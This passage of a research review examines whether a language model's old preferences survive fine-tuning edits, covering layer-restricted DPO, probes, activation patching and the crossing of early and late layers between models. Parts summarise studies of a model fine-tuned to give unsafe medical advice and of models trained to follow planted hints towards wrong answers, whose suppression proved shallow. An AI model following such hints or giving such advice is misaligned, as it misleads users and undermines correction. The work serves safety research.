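| Top 1 | 4.03% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
| Top 3 | 4.05% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| Bottom 1 | 14.94% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
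| Bottom 3 | 16.38% | 25.3% | 7.40 |
| All | 20.16% | 26.2% | 7.47 |

Training only the bottom layers worked much better than training only the top ones. Training the top layers more than doubled Arena-Hard scores but lowered MT-Bench scores. The contrast was similar for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 1.85–3.52% on AlpacaEval 2 with the top layers trained and 9.24–9.49% with the bottom layers trained.

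Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the same comparison for Llama-3.1-8B in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. The two papers share a lead author, and all 16 scores in the four rows with restricted training are identical, so this is the same experiment, not a replication.

The learning rate may account for some of the difference. All four restricted runs used the same learning rate and DPO strength, while the researchers tuned those settings for the full model. On Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold change in the learning rate could move full DPO's AlpacaEval score from 12.05% to 25.20%. That difference is about as large as the one between training the top layers and training the bottom layers, so a fair comparison would require tuning the settings separately for each set of layers.

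Zhu and colleagues also inserted a copy of the first layer at the start of the network, set it to pass its input through unchanged, and trained only that copy. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way reached 20.45% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as when every layer was trained.

Even if training changes only the earliest layers, the margin might not reverse until near the output. The change could act like an added instruction that takes effect in later layers, much as the instruction to avoid a word made the last two layers of Qwen2.5-7B suppress it.

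### Preference training in larger blocks

Chen, Dong and Zhang restricted training to larger blocks of nine neighbouring layers in Qwen2.5-7B or eleven in Llama-3.1-8B. They used DPO with LoRA on the attention weights in these layers. For each block, they did three training runs on 10,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows the DPO loss on preference pairs left out of training. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. The table also gives each block's improvement as a share of the improvement from training all layers, calculated from the average losses. Layer numbers start at 0.

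| Model and layers trained | Loss | Share of the all-layer improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, earliest block (0–10) | 0.670 | 60% |
| Llama, best block (6–16) | 0.656 | 97% |
| Llama, latest block (21–31) | 0.682 | 30% |
| Qwen, earliest block (0–8) | 0.692 | 7% |
| Qwen, best block (13–21) | 0.675 | 94% |
| Qwen, latest block (19–27) | 0.685 | 41% |

Training worked best on blocks near the middle. Training the latest block worked poorly in Llama, which agrees with the results for the top layers, but in Qwen the earliest block was much worse. So the bottom of the network is not always the best place to train. The two studies differ in their data, measures and trained weights, any of which could explain the disagreement.

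Chen, Dong and Zhang also took models trained with adapters in every layer and switched off the adapters in all but one third of the network. In Llama, the middle third alone kept 65% of the improvement in loss, the early third 50% and the late third 13%. In Qwen, the same thirds kept 77%, 16% and 29%. So the late adapters alone kept little of the improvement, even when training could use every layer.

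This is evidence against a self-contained correction in the late layers for these preferences. But the late adapters were trained together with the earlier ones and may have relied on information from them. Switching the earlier adapters off would remove that information, so the 13% figure does not measure how much the late third contributed to the full model.

In an earlier, exploratory test on the HelpSteer2 preference dataset, training only the last third of the layers barely changed the loss, which ended at 0.689 in Llama and 0.693 in Qwen, compared with 0.653 and 0.662 when all layers were trained. The researchers later found a bug in how that version of their code split text into tokens, so they treat these results as background.

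A lower loss didn't reliably produce better replies either. In Llama, concentrating the adapters in the middle layers gave a lower loss than spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers, but two AI judges preferred the replies from the spread-out version. For a forced choice, the loss on preference pairs is probably more relevant than the quality of a long reply, though neither measures the margin between the two answer letters.

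The best depth to train also depends on the task. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) trained one layer of Llama2-7B at a time on mathematics problems. Training higher layers improved accuracy on mathematics more than training lower ones, and reduced the model's general knowledge less.

### Could the last layers reverse a one-letter choice?

Training only the late layers seems a poor way to teach broad conversational preferences, because they affect the content and organisation of a whole reply, while a forced choice only requires a change in one margin at one position.

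In principle, a single late layer could reverse every such choice. If $d$ is again the direction that determines the margin, the layer could replace $h$ with

$$h'=h-2\,\frac{d\cdot h}{d\cdot d}\,d.$$

This reflects the vector across the plane where the margin is zero. The vector's length and therefore the normalisation scale stay the same, so a margin of 3 becomes exactly −3. A real layer would only need to approximate this at the answer position.

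The difficulty, as with the citizen assembly edit, is reversing some answers while keeping the rest. Whether training can teach the late layers to do this reliably has to be tested.

Some of the block results are compatible with a late reversal. After training only Qwen's last nine layers, 59.0% of the held-out pairs moved in the intended direction, almost the same as the 59.4% after training every layer. But the average shift was only about a third as large, at 0.017 compared with 0.048. A shift that small can reverse a choice only when the original margin is close to zero.

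Billa also tested a simple two-way decision, whether one sentence follows another. Training only BERT's last layer brought the loss within 5% of full fine-tuning after 2,000 steps. This may not show that one late layer can be enough, because the layer may only have learned to stop favouring "yes". BERT began by answering "yes" to 88% of the questions, when only half the answers should have been "yes". In a related experiment of the same length, the loss ended near 0.69, which is what random guessing gives.

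Researchers could test this directly by taking a 32-layer model whose preferences they can already decode and training it towards three targets: reversing every choice, reversing only choices about taxes, and matching the citizen assembly's votes. For each target, they would train different sets of layers, including the last 1, 4, 8 or 16, blocks of the same sizes in the early and middle layers, and all 32. The embeddings and unembedding would stay frozen in every run.

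Blocks of the same size should have the same number of trainable weights, and every set of layers needs its own learning rate and several training runs. The test questions should cover policies absent from training, with the options shown in both orders. The main results would be the share of intended reversals that occur and the share of other choices that stay the same. Testing both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would also help, since Deng's inverted versions of Llama and Qwen seemed to change at different depths.

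If training only the last four layers reverses the right answers about as well as training all 32, late overwrite is feasible for that target. Ordinary training may still work differently, because it can also change the middle layers. If training the last four layers fails even after careful tuning, but training four middle layers succeeds, a correction confined to the end of the network is unlikely to explain the same edit. Successful late-only models could also be used to check cross-patching, since joining the original's early layers to the edited model's late layers should reproduce the edited model exactly.

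## Does what the middle layers show still affect the choice?

A probe may show that an edited model still ranks the carbon tax above the interest-rate rise at layer 16, even though the model now chooses the rate rise. The probe alone cannot show whether that old ranking affects the new answer. To find out, researchers have to change what the middle layers contain, or swap the later layers that use their output, and see whether the choice changes.

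### Readable but unused

An old preference could stay readable for several reasons. The probe may be detecting the edited model's representation of what somebody else would choose. For example, if the original model's preferences resembled those of economists, a probe trained on it may respond to the edited model's knowledge that economists favour a policy, which the edit need not remove. Late layers may also produce the new answer by reversing the old preference, which requires it to be present. Or the old preference may be left over because training rewarded only the new answers, and a representation that no longer affects the answer does not reduce the reward, so training would not have removed it.

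Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found information that a probe could read but models failed to use. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In all six base models, a probe at the last token separated true statements from false ones perfectly. But one of them, Apertus 1.5 8B, tended to give "True" a higher score for the false statements than for the true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers were essentially perfect. The probe's accuracy did not reflect this improvement because it was already perfect before fine-tuning.

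Smaller systems show the same gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could decode three variables in transformers that process bracket sequences. Removing the directions for two of the variables barely affected performance, while blocking the attention link that supplied the third ruined it. Probes can also miss information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer tokens in image models that count objects changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little from those tokens. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the objects' tokens, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction.

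Gilg and colleagues' steering of preferences worked best several layers before their probe did. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found a similar pattern for preferences about time, which could be read most clearly in the upper layers but changed most effectively in the middle ones.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". A researcher stores the vector at one layer and token of the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the stored vector inserted at the same layer and token. If the model now outputs "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information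 was somewhere else.

The same method works between two models that share an architecture. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives both models the same prompt and copies activations from the specialised model into the base model's run, so any difference between the activations comes from training. To measure the effect on a preference, one can adapt a formula from *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) and calculate how much of the original margin a patch restores:

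$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{edited}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{edited}}}.$$

If the original margin is 3, the edited one is −3 and the patched one is 1.5, then $R$ is 0.75.

That study used learned prefixes to flip a model's judgements about syllogisms, then patched in activations from runs without the prefix. At layer 35 of a 40-layer Qwen model, patching every prompt token removed 80% of the change, but patching only the answer token removed 5%. A patch at one token can therefore have little effect even when the layer affects the judgement.

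Suppose a researcher copies the original model's layer 16 vectors, at every token, into the edited model. If training changed how the middle layers weigh the policies, the edited model should now give the original's answer. If late overwrite is right, the two models' vectors are nearly the same at that layer, so the patch should do almost nothing. But a null result only weakly supports any hypothesis, because patches fail for many other reasons.

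A successful patch may also transfer something other than a preference. Gilg and colleagues ran their end-of-turn patch between opposite task orders at all of Gemma's layers at once, and it flipped 84% of choices. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the patch still flipped 31%, so the vectors partly carried an instruction to pick whichever task was in a certain position. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced the flips only to 75%. When comparing an original and an edited model, it would make sense to swap the options for one of them, to see whether the patch transfers the choice of a policy or the choice of a letter.

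Pasted vectors also often push a model into states it never reaches by itself, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows. According to the review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a patch may work through a pathway that is normally dormant, and later layers may partly repair the damage. A changed answer shows that a patch can influence the choice, but not necessarily how the model normally makes it.

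### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, extends patching into a comparison that suits late overwrite well. It divides each network at a boundary and runs the early layers of one model into the late stack of the other. Let $U_O$ and $U_E$ be the residual streams that the original and edited models' early layers produce, and $L_O$ and $L_E$ their late stacks. The score $Y(U,L)$ is the logit of the token that the edited model prefers minus the logit of the token that the original prefers. There are four combinations, and they give the effect of the edited late stack on each model's upstream state:

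$$\Delta_O=Y(U_O,L_E)-Y(U_O,L_O),$$

$$\Delta_E=Y(U_E,L_E)-Y(U_E,L_O).$$

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

$$C=\Delta_E-\Delta_O.$$

If $C$ is near zero, the edited model's late layers work equally well on either model's state. If $C$ is positive, they work better on the state from the edited model's own early layers.

Zhou's original models are base models, and the edited ones are versions that developers trained further. Both models continue the same prompt until they first choose different next tokens, and Zhou scores the four combinations at that point. The late stack receives the whole residual stream at every token and recomputes everything after the boundary. All four combinations use the edited model's unembedding, so differences between the two models' unembeddings can't affect the comparison. Pasting a model's own state back into itself reproduced its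 output exactly.

One of the edited models was OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, with the boundary at layer 19 of 32. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits on the base model's state and 3.28 on its own. The interaction of −0.15 was indistinguishable from zero. OpenMath2's late layers had learned something substantial that also worked on the base model's state, which had no mathematics training behind it.

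In instruction-tuned models, by contrast, the late layers' effect depended largely on the early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the instruction model's late layers added 2.44 logits when they followed its own early layers, but only 0.76, less than a third as much, when they followed the base model's. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, averaged 1.68 logits and ranged from 1.25 to 2.53 across the five pairs. Swapping in the instruction model's late layers moved its token to first place in 22% of cases after the base model's early layers, compared with 51% after its own.

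Zhou also followed Tülu, another model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, through its training. The interaction was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 in the final version. Zhou scores each version where it first departs from the base model, so the three figures come from different tokens and don't isolate the effect of DPO. The increase may therefore not mean that preference optimisation makes the late layers depend more on the early ones.

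### Same responses, different computation

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of these results, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to answer short problems as plain text, in JSON, in XML, or with the answer reversed. The prompt requested the format in ordinary language in one version and with a made-up code such as "DAX" in the other. Both versions used the same problems, correct responses and training settings, and every model followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

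The interaction was 5.56 logits larger with the codes on Qwen and 4.18 logits larger on Llama, and it was larger with the codes in all six pairs of training runs. Its level varied a lot, and in Llama it was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes. The experiment therefore shows that a new kind of request makes the late layers depend more on the edited early layers, but not that they always end up depending on them.

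In Zhou's interpretation, a base model already represents the request when it reads "answer in JSON", so changed late layers can act on the base model's state. "DAX" means nothing to the base model, so the edited early layers have to learn what it refers to and pass that on. Without their signal, the late layers have nothing to act on.

A selective preference edit could work the same way. Suppose the early layers learn to mark questions about taxes, and the late layers reverse the preference whenever the mark is present. The mark need not affect the logits of A and B, so a lens would show the old preference lasting until the late layers. The curve would look just like late overwrite, but the edited late layers would not reverse the preference if they were run on the original model's state, because that state lacks the mark.

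Across the five pairs, the interaction stayed positive wherever Zhou placed the boundary, falling from 1.80 at half depth to 0.34 when only the final layer was swapped. But scoring the first disagreement selects cases with a strong interaction, which was only 56% as large at random later disagreements. The evidence from the released models is only a correlation between training and the interaction, and the controlled experiment covers two models and a simple formatting task. None of Zhou's models had been through an edit that reversed its preferences.

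### The four combinations on a preference edit

The next table applies the method to one question, using invented numbers. The original model's margin is 3, the edited model's is −3, and the boundary comes after layer 24 of 32. The score $Y$ is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive effect is a shift towards the new answer.

| | Self-contained late overwrite | Late change that needs altered early layers | Change complete before the boundary |
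|---|---|---|---|
| Margin: original early, original late | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Margin: original early, edited late | −3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Margin: edited early, original late | 3 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Margin: edited early, edited late | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Late effect on original state, $\Delta_O$ | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Late effect on edited state, $\Delta_E$ | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Interaction, $C$ | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An interaction $C$ of zero can mean that the late stack accounts for all of the divergence in preference or for none of it, so any report of $C$ has to include $\Delta_O$. If training changed only the layers after the boundary, $C$ must be exactly zero.

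The best test for the old preference combines the edited model's early layers with the original late stack. If this combination gives the old answer, the edited model's middle layers still contain what the original model needed to choose the carbon tax. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the original model's own layers use the information to produce the answer. But the edited late stack might not use the old preference, and might produce the new answer from other information.

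Researchers should also run the four combinations on questions that the edit didn't affect. If the late layers have learned a selective reversal, the margins on those questions should stay roughly the same. If the late layers lower every margin by 6 when given the original model's state, they may have learned a general reversal that the edited early layers normally prevent.

### Real changes that reach the middle layers

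Laubrock combined layers from base and fine-tuned checkpoints, switching between them at several boundaries, and the results depend heavily on where the switch occurs. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the hybrid judged negated statements as well as the fine-tuned model. With 16 base layers, it ranked them backwards, as the base model had. Most of the repair was therefore in layers 9 to 16. The change looks self-contained in the later layers if the boundary is after layer 8, but the later layers contribute nothing if it is after layer 16.

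Results from a second task fit late overwrite less well, because they show that an early change can stop a model from using information that remains readable. Laubrock asked models whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes fitted to the text's tokens generally worked about as well when transferred between base and post-trained models, so the information there had survived. Yet fine-tuning made Apertus's answers about textbook summaries worse, and replacing the base model's first 8 layers with fine-tuned ones was enough to ruin its judgements, even with 24 base layers above them.

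Patching showed how this could happen. At layer 16, swapping the two checkpoints' vectors at the summary's tokens made no difference, but swapping them at the question after it transferred the whole change. Fine-tuning had altered how the model carried information from the text to the question. Similarly, an edited model might still represent the carbon tax favourably at the words "carbon tax" without passing that on to the token where it answers.

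Some of the damage came from mixing the checkpoints, since the hybrid with 8 fine-tuned layers did worse than either parent. When Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on plain factual statements, which both parents judged about equally well, the hybrids performed about as well as their parents. But the models were much better at that task, and small disturbances matter more when a model is performing near chance. A fairer control for preferences would use choices that the edit didn't target, with margins as small as those on the edited questions.

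In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) tested human preferences by patching activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model, one layer at a time. The test used 80 pairs of better and worse replies and measured how much more probable the better reply became relative to the worse one. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16, and was small in the early and late layers. Patching only the four main components of the activations at layer 9 had almost the same effect as patching them in full.

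This counts against a change confined to the late layers, because the two models' middle activations would then be the same and swapping them would have no effect. The evidence is limited to one small model pair and one dataset, and the paper describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned in one place and DPO-trained in another. The weak late effect is also odd. If each patch replaces the entire residual stream, patching the last layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model's preferences. A stronger effect in the middle would then mean that the patched model favours the better replies more than the tuned model does, which can happen when layers from different models don't fit together. Instruction tuning also doesn't deliberately reverse a preference, so the study provides little evidence about whether an old preference survives such a reversal.

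An exploratory experiment in 2026 came closer to undoing an edit. A researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with LoRA to give bad medical advice, searched 1,008 attention heads and slices of feed-forward layers for those that controlled the behaviour, and selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 of 28. The researcher then ran the original model on the same questions and copied its activations into those heads in the edited model. An AI judge rated the answers without being told which model had written each one.

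| Answers to 36 medical questions | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful fine-tune with 17 heads pasted | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The layers after 19 still came from the harmful model, but the model gave mostly safe answers once the middle heads received the original's activations. If the later layers had applied a self-contained correction near the output, they would have kept turning safe answers into harmful ones. The same approach raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30 in a Llama model, after the researcher loosened a limit in the search.

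This shows that the harmful model's late layers could still use the pasted activations. Those activations came from a complete run of the original model, so the result doesn't show that the harmful model was still computing safe answers somewhere. The experiment had one training seed and few questions, and the search chose heads by how well they restored safe answers. Training for bad advice is also a broader change than reversing particular choices, which might involve different heads.

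### Is the old preference still active?

One test is to remove the old preference from the edited model's middle layers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers find a direction with a probe, remove it and measure how behaviour changes. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, each vector $h$ becomes

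$$h'=h-(d\cdot h)\,d.$$

The result depends on what the late layers do with the old leaning. In this invented example, they receive a leaning of +3 towards the old answer.

| What the late layers do | Final margin | Final margin after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the leaning | −3 | 0 |
| Outweigh it with a fixed push of −6 | −3 | −6 |
| Ignore it and compute a new answer | −3 | −3 |

In the first two cases the old preference is active, though it affects the answer in opposite directions. The third case looks the same as a removal that missed its target. When Gilg and colleagues tried the removal on an unedited Gemma, its choices barely changed, whereas removing random directions changed 4–25% of them. Researchers should therefore try the removal on the original model first, because a null result in the edited model is informative only if the original's choices change.

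Removing a fitted direction from a model can change its behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), this cut a behaviour called derailing from 21 of 50 responses to 9, while removing a random direction cut it only to 19. Choosing what to remove is hard, because the features that align best with a probe may not be the ones the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared ways of selecting features from a truth probe. The model's behaviour flipped 17.6% of the time when the selection took account of how active each feature was, nearly three times as often as when it used the features closest to the probe's direction.

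Bypassing the late layers, as Halawi and colleagues and Deng did, tests whether the new answer depends on them. If an edited model returns to its old answers without its last few layers, and the original still gives those answers without the same layers, it is more likely that the edited model's late layers overwrite the old answers. If the new answers remain, the change was complete before those layers. If the original model also fails to give its usual answers without them, the bypass can't show what the edit did, and replacing the edited model's late layers with the original's is a better test.

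Brief retraining on unrelated data tests how firmly the edit holds. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow planted hints towards wrong answers, then trained the habit away. In GPT-OSS-20B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate at which hints changed correct answers from 70.3% to 5.9%. They then trained the models on 6,000 reasoning examples, or on more of the cheating data, and retested them. He, Jiang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning often suppresses behaviour only shallowly, so it returns easily. But GPT-OSS-20B already followed 26.1% of the hints before the cheating training, so a partial return might only be its ordinary behaviour.

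For an edited preference, the retraining data should not favour either answer, because *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* found that edits faded more when later training data opposed them. Besides questions on which the edit reversed the model's preference, the test should include questions on which the original model was indifferent but the edited one is not. If retraining only weakens the edit, the margins on both kinds of question should drift towards zero. If the margins on the reversed preferences cross zero and approach their old values, some of the old preference probably survived the edit. It may have remained in the weights without being active, as GPT-2's toxic units did, so researchers need to decode the middle layers before and after retraining.

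The edit could also persist after the model returns to its old answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models in one direction and then back until their behaviour matched the starting model's. The retrained models still gave the first round's training data a higher probability than the starting model did.

Researchers could test whether the old preference still affects choices, without any intervention, by giving the edited model new formats. They could ask it to rank five policies, write a recommendation or choose in another language. If the old preference determines the choice in some of these formats, it is still active, and the edit depends on the format. If the new preference appears in all of them, the edit is general, although an unused trace of the old one could remain.

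In the medical experiment, adding a "bad advice" direction to the original model reduced its margin for safe options on multiple-choice questions from 25.1 to −0.2. Yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random direction. A preference that seems reversed when the model chooses between two letters may therefore still guide what it writes.
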